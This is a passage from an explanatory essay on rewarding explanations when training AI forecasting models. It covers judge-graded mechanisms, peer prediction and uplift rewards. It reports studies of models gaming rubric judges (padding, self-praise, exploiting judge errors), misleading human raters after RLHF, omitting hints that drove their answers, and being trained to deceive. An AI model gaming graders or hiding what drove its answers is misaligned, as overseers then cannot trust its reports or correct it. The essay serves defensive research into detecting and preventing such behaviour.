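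Markers can also improve without anyone faking them. The tournament organisers randomly assigned some newcomers to training in probability, and Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 of them with 199 untrained newcomers. The trained group wrote longer explanations and scored higher on five patterns, including statistical reasoning and reliance on facts, but the two groups' accuracy was almost identical. An earlier analysis of the tournament did find that training improved accuracy, so this smaller sample may have missed a modest benefit. Still, better markers alone are not enough to establish that forecasts have improved.

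Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four AI models from 2024 prompts that asked for good forecasting habits, such as starting from historical frequencies or breaking the question into parts. In their first study, none of the 38 prompts improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount over a plain request for a forecast. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, worsened the Brier score by 0.03 and moved the average forecast from 13 to 20 percentage points away from 50%. Newer models may respond better, but a designer should check whether requiring a style of reasoning changes the probabilities.

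The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) study the same problem in another setting in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, where people change their data to get a better decision. The more strongly decisions depend on the data, the less informative the data become, so the decision maker does better by committing to give them less weight than seems justified. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) instead estimates how people will respond to a decision rule and builds that response into the rule. Both papers give designers a reason not to turn the regression weights from unrewarded explanations directly into a reward.

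### When the explanation score depends on the probability

The made-up sentence did not affect the reported probability, because a forecaster could write it as easily for one report as for another. Rewarding some of the 60 patterns could distort the report. One pattern concerns whether the explanation matches the stated probability, which GPT-4o saw when it marked each explanation. For example, "A majority of the committee will vote to cut" sounds too certain for a report of 0.60. A forecaster could fix the mismatch by softening the sentence or by raising its report.

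A penalty for extreme confidence creates the opposite problem. Suppose the judge deducts 0.001 whenever the report is above 0.95. A forecaster that believes 0.98 loses only 0.0009 in expected Brier score by reporting 0.95, which is less than the deduction, so it scores better by lowering its report. Extreme confidence was associated with worse forecasts on average in the tournament, but some events are almost certain, and the penalty would discourage forecasters from reporting that.

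The regression also gave a positive weight to explanations that called an outcome inevitable or impossible, even though it gave extreme confidence a negative weight. The distinction may be useful when people write freely, but in training, a model might learn to replace "almost certainly won't happen" with "impossible" and earn a higher score for the same forecast.

### Where explanation scores are useful

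The evidence best supports using explanation scores for screening. After training, a designer can score explanations and send the lowest-scoring ones to a person for review. The score works best at the low end of its range, and screening needs no track record. The designer should set the threshold using their own forecasts and outcomes, because a language model's explanations can differ from the human ones that Karvetski and colleagues studied. Those had a median length of 35 words, while a language model can write pages that mention historical frequencies and opposing views whether or not it used them.

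Explanation scores can also help combine forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only the 10 or 20 that ranked highest on a given measure. They got some of the clearest improvements in the combined forecast when they ranked forecasters by their average explanation quality. Ranking each forecast by its own explanation helped little, especially when they combined forecasts by taking the median, which already limits the influence of outliers. An organisation that runs several bots could therefore weight a new bot's forecasts by its average explanation score, then rely more on its accuracy as its questions resolve.

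In both cases, the score stays informative only while it has no influence on training. Even if the reward formula leaves it out, a developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best explanation scores still favors versions that produce the markers without the reasoning. Rewarding only forecasts that pass the screen has the same effect.

The evidence does not yet justify using explanation-quality scores to pick the single best forecast, or rewarding high scores expecting accuracy to improve. A designer can still have good reason to reward explanations because readers need them. In that case, the designer should keep the accuracy score, as was done for the people judged on both accuracy and explanations, and raters should compare explanations of similar length.

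## Have a judge grade the stated mechanism

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter forecasting model, rewarding it for explanations as well as accuracy. For each yes-or-no question from the prediction market Polymarket, the model received news headlines from before the forecast date, then generated written reasoning and a probability.

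The main reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer without a readable probability got −1, the worst possible. A scoring routine then read the text and made four adjustments:

- a deduction that grew with the amount of out-of-place text in other languages;
- a deduction that grew with the amount of gibberish;
- a fixed deduction if the reasoning did not explain the final answer;
- a bonus that grew with the quality of the explanation, which the routine graded from 0 to 1.

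The paper does not give the sizes of these adjustments, so a reader can't calculate how far the bonus could have moved the reported probabilities.

Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 later questions. The two trained models in the table had also learned from about 100,000 automatically written questions. They differ in training method, and the ReMax entry combines seven forecasts per question.

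| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with a modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

Training clearly improved the model, although the market remained much more accurate. The effect of the explanation bonus is harder to identify. After standard GRPO without the scoring routine, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The share was 13.1% with the routine and the larger set of questions.

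This improvement may not be due to the routine, because a modified GRPO, which does not divide rewards by their spread within each group, brought the share down to 7.9% without it. However, some of that model's answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. The three setups differ in training method, amount of data and use of the routine, and the routine combines four adjustments. No comparison isolates the explanation bonus, so the results don't show whether or how it affected forecast quality.

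### What the outcome can test

A scoring routine can recognize gibberish from the text alone, but it can't check whether a mechanism is right that way. The mechanism field in the rate-cut example reads: "Inflation has fallen faster than the bank projected, so a majority of the committee will vote to cut." Published figures and the committee's decision will show whether the claims about inflation and the vote are true, but nothing will establish whether the fall in inflation caused the vote. The minutes may mention inflation, weak hiring and trouble abroad, and members who voted the same way may have had different reasons.

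The forecaster gives a 40% chance that the bank will hold rates, in which case there is no cut to explain. Falling inflation may still have been the most likely route to a cut, but nobody can check that if no cut happened.

A designer can get some of the same information without a judge by turning the checkable part of the mechanism into forecasts. The forecaster gives three probabilities:

- inflation comes in below the bank's projection: 0.80;
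- the bank cuts if inflation is below the projection: 0.70;
- the bank cuts if it is not: 0.20.

These imply a probability of 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.60 for a cut, which matches the main forecast. The designer scores the first number with the Brier score once the inflation figures are out, then scores whichever of the other two applies. The forecaster still does best by reporting each number honestly. For instance, the expected loss on the second is 0.80 × [(p − 0.70)² + 0.21], which is lowest at p = 0.70. Multiplying a proper score by the chance that it applies doesn't change the best report, provided the forecaster can't affect that chance.

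A bond trader can see from the gap between 0.70 and 0.20 how much the forecast depends on inflation, which is much of what the mechanism field was meant to show. The gap does not establish that inflation causes the decision, since a slump could both lower inflation and prompt a cut. The designer should also write the questions, because a forecaster that chose its own could ask whether the committee will meet at all, answer 0.99 and receive almost no penalty.

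### Did the stated reason produce the number?

A stated mechanism can correctly describe how the bank behaves without being the reason the forecaster reported 0.60. Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A trader who reads that a forecast rests on inflation will revise it when new inflation figures come out, which is a mistake if the model actually copied the market's odds.

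*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested faithfulness by removing news articles from a forecaster's prompt, one at a time, across 354 questions. In 460 of 1,303 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between repeated runs of the same prompt.

The exact share is uncertain. The researchers measured changes in reasoning by word and character overlap, which could miss a change to one decisive sentence. They also averaged each probability over only three runs, so some of the 460 shifts may be due to chance. Still, the size of the shift in the forecast correlated only weakly with the change in the reasoning overall (0.22).

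The same forecaster disclosed the influence of planted evidence much more often. When the researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 questions, it accepted and cited the article's claims on 81.2% of questions, and accepted them without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. A reader could therefore often see which article had misled the model.

In another test, the researchers made a larger forecaster answer immediately, without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the answer it most often reached with reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. So on most questions, the model would have given the same answer without reasoning first. This weakens the case for reading its explanation as a record of how it reached its forecast, though the explanation may still be correct.

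Explanations can also leave out a decisive influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Three ways of classifying acknowledgments in the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. The difference matters because a mechanism field is part of the final answer. In forecasting, a market price among the search results could serve as the hint. A model might move to 0.60 because the market is at 0.60, then give inflation as the mechanism.

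Also reading the full reasoning would help, but rewarding it may make it less informative. Turtel and colleagues' routine checked the reasoning itself for an explanation, so training directly rewarded making that text look like a good explanation. Young also cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training increased models' use of hints to earn reward, but the models mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time.

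A developer with access to the model's internals can also use its activations as evidence. In the tests with removed and planted articles, a small classifier using the forecaster's internal activations predicted the direction of the change in the forecast 84% of the time, and 78.5% of the time in the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. Such a classifier could help an auditor find forecasts whose explanations leave something out, but it would not identify what was missing.

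### A limit on training for honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on answers alone cannot guarantee honesty about things the developers can't observe, so better grading may not train a forecaster to give its real reasons.

In this model, an evaluator rewards the answers it believes to be true. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most likely, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer it expects the evaluator to accept. If the evaluator is right about everything in training, the two agents give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only in later situations where the evaluator would be wrong. The rewards in training therefore don't favor the honest agent, so training may produce the simulator.

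The result is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all situations is then a simulator. Suppose a judge believes that central banks cut rates only when inflation falls. A forecaster that has worked out that most of the committee is worried about a struggling lender this time still gets a better grade for writing about inflation.

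The proof assumes that training doesn't favor one agent over another when both perform equally well. It therefore doesn't cover a method that happens to favor honest agents, or one that uses a model's internals to identify them. When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the theorem shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely one is. The proof also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

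Friedl and colleagues consider only questions about the values of those variables, such as whether most committee members are worried about a lender. They leave questions about cause and effect to future work, so the theorem does not directly cover "Why will the bank cut?" But that question is hardly easier to grade, since the answer usually depends on the same kind of hidden facts.

### Longer stories are less likely to be true

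A judge can also favor a mechanism because it is more detailed. Suppose the forecaster explains the cut in three steps: inflation falls below the bank's projection, two undecided members then change their minds, and the governor puts a cut to the vote at this meeting and wins it. If each step has a probability of 0.80 once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.80³, or about 0.51.

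The judge gives 0.01 for each step, because each makes the explanation look more thorough. The forecaster therefore adds more steps, such as a weak jobs report or a speech that prepares the markets, while its belief in a cut stays at 0.60.

| Steps in the story | Probability that the whole story happens | Probability of a cut in some other way | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
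| 4 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The expected Brier score is the same in every row. Only the bonus changes, and it rewards the forecaster for describing a less and less likely path. With five steps, almost half the probability of a cut comes from paths the explanation leaves out.

If a cut required all three of the original steps, its probability could not exceed 0.51, so a report of 0.60 would contradict the explanation. A designer can catch this by asking for a probability for each step and comparing the product with the main forecast.

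But people often find a detailed story more probable than a plain one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known example, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

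Language models that know this puzzle may still fail to apply the rule behind it. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev answered a puzzle of this type correctly in all 500 attempts but got an edited version with the same logic wrong in all 500. The most likely reason is that it recognized the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changes the Linda puzzle to make the answer obvious. The description now includes the fact that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the model must judge whether that is more probable than her being a bank teller. The paper uses a solution by o1 as an example of reasoning that goes wrong.

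This is weak evidence about today's judges, and none of it concerns forecasts. But a judge that solves the textbook puzzle may still miss that adding a fifth step makes a mechanism less probable. A designer can test this by giving the judge the same forecast with a three-step and a five-step mechanism and comparing the grades.

There is better evidence that checklists encourage models to add content. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the rubrics they used to train models on medical and science questions. Items that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that checked whether claims were correct or penalized unwanted content carried 8.6%.

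They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the medical questions, using a capable judge. Three leading models compared its answers from before and after training. With the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The answers also became much longer and contained more false claims.

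Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would prevent this. They suggest adding items that penalize specific faults. For a mechanism field, the designer could deduct points for steps that the sources contradict or that could be removed without changing the forecast. Capping the number of steps is simpler, but a forecaster that earns 0.01 per step will probably write as many as the cap allows.

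### How training exploits a judge's mistakes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of models that learned to persuade their judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a reward model in place of the people. Wen and colleagues used it to train models to answer questions about long stories and solve programming problems. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program.

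In the story task with a general-purpose reward model, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. People accepted wrong answers 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% afterwards. For wrong programs, acceptance rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with selective quotations or more convincing invented evidence.

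Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the setup. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained saw too little of the story to answer about 86–88% of the questions. Chandna and colleagues gave both models enough text, switched to a newer base model and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

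This leaves the original result in doubt, but the new experiment covers only one of the three settings and does not repeat the tests with people. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the hacking did not return, so the missing text was not the only cause. In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team argues that withholding the story was realistic because people with little time cannot check a long document.

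Whoever is right about the experiment, a judge who sees only a mechanism field can, like that reward model, tell whether "inflation has fallen faster than the bank projected" sounds reasonable, but not whether it is true. As with citations, the judge needs to read the sources. Chandna and colleagues' results suggest that this could make a large difference when the answer is in the text, but the reason for a future rate cut may not be in any document yet.

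Even a well-informed judge makes mistakes, and training can teach a model to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues examined rubric items for which a model had just started to earn credit, and counted the credit as mistaken if three leading models all rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the mistaken share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

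The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, and all of them could easily occur with mechanism fields.

| What the judge did | Share of mistakes | How it might happen in the rate-cut example |
|---|---|---|
| Gave full credit when only part of the item was present | 36.0% | The item asks who will change their vote and why, and the forecaster gives only the names |
| Gave credit for something the answer did not state | 34.6% | The forecaster gives the inflation rate, and the judge assumes that it is below the projection |
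| Accepted something related but different | 29.4% | The judge treats "the economy is slowing" as if it meant "inflation is falling" |

The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A designer can make some of these mistakes less likely by splitting compound items, so that "who will change their vote" and "why" earn credit separately.

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit a judge, because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. One judge graded each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a single irrelevant feature. The model in training, Qwen3-4B, received only the total, while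 the researchers tracked the two scores separately.

They tried four features on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the table, the start of hacking is the training step when the bonus was clearly inflating the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The last column gives the score on a separate test of the same kind of task.

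| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking began | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Praise for its own answer | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | None | – | 47.4 |
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
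| Medical | Praise for its own answer | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on medical questions, so rewarding self-praise made it worse at both tasks.

The model tended to exploit a feature sooner if, early in training, that feature had appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took much longer to exploit it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is worrying for anyone who grades mechanisms, because historical figures and named committee members often accompany good explanations. If a judge overrates these details, that might be among the first flaws a forecaster exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that a designer can often predict before training which flaw a model will exploit first, by multiplying how often the model already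 produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to detect hacking from the training records. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a feature that the model might be exploiting, and searched for the step at which that feature became common. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking started were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Since the model was hacking in every run in this comparison, the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

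A designer can compare early and late answers without special software. They can read the 20 highest-graded mechanism fields from the start of training beside the 20 highest-graded from the latest week, looking for phrases, formats or kinds of detail that have become more common. Choosing forecasts with similar Brier scores helps rule out better forecasting as the reason for any difference.

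## Score an explanation by its effect on other forecasters

A designer can score an explanation by how much it helps other forecasters, rather than have a judge grade the text. If the outcome will eventually be known, the designer can reward explanations that make other people's forecasts more accurate. If nobody will ever learn the answer, as with *why* the bank cut its rate, the designer can use peer prediction, which rewards a report according to how well it predicts other agents' reports.

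### Paying for agreement

Suppose two forecasters must judge whether falling inflation was the main reason for a rate cut. Beforehand, yes and no are equally likely. The forecasters read different documents, and each reaches a conclusion that is right 80% of the time. Their mistakes are independent. They reach the same conclusion when both are right (0.64) or both are wrong (0.04), so each expects a 0.68 probability that the other agrees.

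The designer treats each forecaster's answer as a forecast of the other's answer. "Yes" counts as a probability of 0.68 that the other forecaster says yes, and "no" counts as 0.32. The payment is the negative Brier score of that forecast. If both forecasters report what they concluded, each earns −0.218 on average. A forecaster that reverses its answer while the other stays honest earns −0.347 on average. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither forecaster can gain by changing its behavior alone. The designer does not need to know why the bank cut to calculate the payments.

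Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If both forecasters always say "yes", each assigns a probability of 0.68 to an outcome that is certain and scores −0.102. That is better than the score for honesty, and neither has to read anything. A forecaster that switched to "no" on its own would score −0.462, so neither has a reason to switch.

Later mechanisms remove the reward for uninformative agreement. Multi-task peer prediction takes the rate at which two forecasters agree on the same question and subtracts the rate at which their answers match across different questions. Honest forecasters agree 68% of the time on the same question and 50% across unrelated ones, a difference of 0.18. Two forecasters who always say "yes" agree every time in both cases, so they score zero. Under the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, respondents also predict how others will answer,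 and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted score higher. If everyone says "yes" and everyone expects it, no answer is more common than predicted, so none is favored.

Another approach has a third party predict one forecaster's answer before and after seeing the other's. The payment is the increase in the log of the probability that the third party gave to the answer the forecaster actually reported. The last column of the table assumes the third party knows whether the forecasters are normally honest, always say "yes" or reverse their answers.

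| What the two forecasters do | Brier payment | Agreement on the same question minus agreement across questions | Gain in the third party's log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | −0.218 | 0.18 | 0.066 |
| One reverses its answers (its own payment) | −0.347 | −0.18 | −0.205 |
| Both always say "yes" | −0.102 | 0 | 0 |
| Both reverse their answers | −0.218 | 0.18 | 0.066 |

The last row remains a problem for all these methods because, without any known answers, a pair that consistently reverses "yes" and "no" looks exactly like an honest pair. This is less of a worry than always saying "yes", because reversing takes as much reading as answering honestly and earns no higher reward.

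### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses the third-party approach to evaluate and train language models. An "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's exact answer, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. The participant whose answer the expert sees, called the source, is scored by the change in log probability. The participants take turns in each role. The expert can receive a log score for its own predictions, which gives it a reason to be honest too.

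Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning that they agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. Everyone being honest is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average reward. The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one answer helps to predict another. An honest source's average reward is the mutual information between its answer and its peer's. Disguising an answer can't add information, so it can't raise this reward, and always saying "yes" reduces it to zero.

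This works only if the expert adapts to what the participants do. If it kept treating their answers as honest, two forecasters that always said "yes" would each score ln(0.68/0.50), or about 0.31, more than four times what they would score by answering honestly. Qiu and colleagues give the expert both participants' answers to three earlier questions, so it has some chance of detecting this.

The second theorem drops the shared prior, which is unrealistic for models with different training. It assumes instead that each agent's prior is an independent draw from the same population. It also limits how strongly one answer can predict another (I₀) and how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ (L₀), both on a log scale. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at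 least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here |A| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a yes-or-no question with both limits set to 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts. Even then, a participant could gain up to 0.1 by deviating, which is more than the 0.066 earned by being honest in the example. The experiments used a handful of participants and usually one expert, so they test whether the method works in practice more than they test this guarantee.

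In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the model they had taught to deceive to prefer the higher-scoring answers. The questions came from a pool of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. The expert had only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the grades of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

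Small experts were often better at detecting deception than larger ones. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, an expert with 0.5 billion parameters gave the honest copy the higher score 80% of the time, compared with 44% for an expert with 3 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies on the source because it can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading source damages the expert's prediction more and loses more reward. Models that graded answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5–20 times their size.

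Honest mistakes are harder to detect than deliberate deception. For individual answers, the correlation between peer-prediction score and correctness was 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. For a direct judge with 7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.24. When the researchers compared average scores with accuracy by subject area, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They did not test forecasts, but questions about central banks probably resemble general knowledge more than mathematics.

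The expert also predicts the peer's whole answer, typically 300–1,000 words of reasoning, so a source could earn part of its reward by helping the expert predict the peer's style. A designer who wants to reward the content of a mechanism should have the expert predict a short answer instead, such as the main reason for the cut.

### When forecasters share the same mistakes

Language models often learn from the same web pages, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose newspapers tend to offer a popular explanation for each rate decision, which points to inflation half the time and is right 60% of the time. If two models trained on those newspapers both repeat it, they always agree on the same question and agree half the time across questions, so each scores 0.50 under the multi-task method. If they instead reported their own conclusions, which are right 80% of the time, each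 would score only 0.18. The gap is wider under the third-party method, at about 0.69 for the popular explanation and 0.07 for their own conclusions.

Repeating the newspapers is also an equilibrium, since a model that switched to its own conclusion would agree with the other model less often. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers agents who disguise their own answers but not agents who base their reports on something else they both know. Adding more models trained on the same articles wouldn't help either, because the second theorem requires independent draws.

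Qiu and colleagues found similar results when the participants came from three model families, but different developers train on much of the same text. In another test, with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the copies were deceptive. A mistake shared by half the participants could have the same effect. With a much smaller expert, honest answers scored higher except when three of the four copies were deceptive, where the results were unclear.

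A designer can test for shared mistakes with questions whose answers are known. If two forecasters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 4% of yes-or-no questions. If both are wrong on 15%, they share most of their mistakes, and their agreement is poor evidence. Giving them different documents may help, but they will still have what they learned in training.

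In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose reciprocal scoring for human forecasters answering questions that take decades to resolve. The organisers randomly assign forecasters with good records to two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Keeping the teams apart is meant to prevent collusion and lazy guesses. Karger and his colleagues concede that the teams may still agree because they share misconceptions.

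### Paying for what an explanation adds

If the outcome will eventually be known, the designer can reward accuracy instead of agreement. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) design such a payment for forecasters whose evidence overlaps. Forecasters often rely on some of the same facts, and their probabilities alone don't show which ones.

Suppose two forecasters each read part of the evidence from the earlier rate-cut calculation. One reads the minutes and the inflation figures and reports 0.69. The other reads the inflation and wage figures and reports 0.50. Someone who treats these reports as separate evidence counts the inflation figures twice and arrives at 0.75. If the forecasters explain what evidence they used, that person can count the inflation figures once and arrive at 0.60, which improves their expected Brier score by 0.15², or about 0.02. Averaging the two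 reports would also give about 0.60, but only by luck, because 0.75 would be right if the forecasters had reached the same numbers from entirely different evidence.

In the model, each expert's evidence is a sum of pieces that are independent given the outcome, and experts may share some pieces. A rationale reveals which pieces an expert has, so later experts can add only what is new. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that all experts start from the same prior, that the evidence follows a bell curve and that any two experts share the same fraction ρ of their evidence. Without rationales, t experts provide as much information as t/(1 + (t − 1)ρ) independent experts. If ρ is one half, ten experts are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 2. With rationales, the total depends on how quickly the new evidence from each additional expert shrinks.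 If the second expert adds half as much as the first, and each later one adds about 29% less than the one before, ten experts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones.

To encourage experts to write rationales, Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying them for their effect on a supervisor's log score. Experts arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and send the supervisor a probability, with or without a rationale. The supervisor then states its own probability, for which it earns a log score. Once the outcome is known, each expert earns the change it caused in that score, multiplied by a factor *a* that the designer sets. If the supervisor moves from 0.50 to 0.60, the expert gains 0.18*a* if the bank cuts and loses 0.22*a* if it holds. An expert that believes the probability of a cut is 0.60 therefore expects to gain 0.02*a*.

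The argument for honesty goes as follows:

1. The supervisor does best to state its real belief, because the log score is strictly proper.
2. If the experts are honest, the latest one has already combined everything known so far. The supervisor has no evidence of its own, so it adopts that expert's probability.
3. An expert would then earn the same with or without a rationale. Writing one takes effort, so nobody does.
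4. This hurts the supervisor, because later experts can't separate new evidence from old.
5. The supervisor therefore commits in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale. If *a* is large enough to cover the effort, there is an equilibrium in which every expert writes a rationale and everyone reports honestly.

The commitment is awkward for a person, who would have to ignore a useful number whenever it came without an explanation. A program can keep to it more easily, and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using a language model as the supervisor.

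The payment also covers an expert's effort only on average, before the expert knows what its evidence shows. An expert whose evidence leaves the supervisor's probability unchanged expects to earn nothing, so it does better by staying silent than by writing a rationale. The equilibrium in the last step therefore requires experts to commit to writing before they look at the evidence. Otherwise, the supervisor will hear about surprising evidence but not evidence that confirms the current forecast.

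Experts have less incentive to be honest about their rationales than about their probabilities. An expert loses reward by misreporting its probability, but it receives the same reward for any rationale that leads to that probability. For example, it could rely on the inflation figures but write about the minutes. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also rewarding each expert with a share of the supervisor's later scores, because a false rationale would lower those scores by causing later experts to count evidence twice or discard new evidence. They leave experiments to future work.

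A version sketched for questions without a known outcome stops at random and scores earlier reports against the supervisor's last belief. Later experts can correct misleading rationales, but not a mistake that all the experts share.

### Testing an explanation on a separate model

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, directly measure whether reasoning helps the model that reads it. They train a "planner" model to write reasoning for mathematics and programming problems. A second model, the "executor", reads this plan and produces the answer. The executor's parameters stay fixed, so any improvement in its answers must come from better plans.

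For each plan, the researchers measure uplift, which is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it. In the main setup, they estimate each rate from three attempts. A reward model also grades the plan's quality from 0 to 1. The full reward is

0.5 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × quality × uplift.

The second term gives no reward to a well-written plan that makes no difference, and it penalizes a harmful plan more if the plan is well written. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on four programming benchmarks.

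| Reward used in training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Correctness only | 52.3% |
| Correctness and quality | 51.6% |
| Quality × uplift only | 52.7% |
| Correctness and quality × uplift | 54.9% |

Adding the quality grade on its own did slightly worse than rewarding correctness alone. Multiplying the grade by uplift gave the best result, and the plans were shorter, averaging 136 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 166 for the planner trained on correctness alone. The full reward also beat correctness alone by 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points in two other model families and on mathematics. But the method is sensitive to its settings. With five attempts instead of three, the programming result fell to 53.2%, less than one point above training on correctness alone.

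A designer could adapt this to forecasting by replacing the executor with a fixed reader model that gives a probability before and after reading an explanation. The reward would be the improvement in the reader's Brier score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the same measure for human teams, averaging the improvement over everyone who reads an explanation. In the table, the reader starts at 0.50 and the forecaster's own probability of a cut is 0.60.

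| Reader's probability afterwards | Change | Expected improvement in the reader's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.0096 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.0800 |

A reward for changing the reader's mind would favor the last row. Rewarding improvements in the reader's accuracy instead gives the forecaster no reason to exaggerate, because the reward is highest when the explanation brings the reader to the forecaster's own belief. Padding that doesn't change the reader's probability gets no reward.

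This signal is much noisier than a programming test. An explanation that moves the reader from 0.50 to 0.58 earns 0.074 if the bank cuts and loses 0.086 if the bank holds. The average gain is only 0.0096, so it would take about 270 independent questions like this one for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

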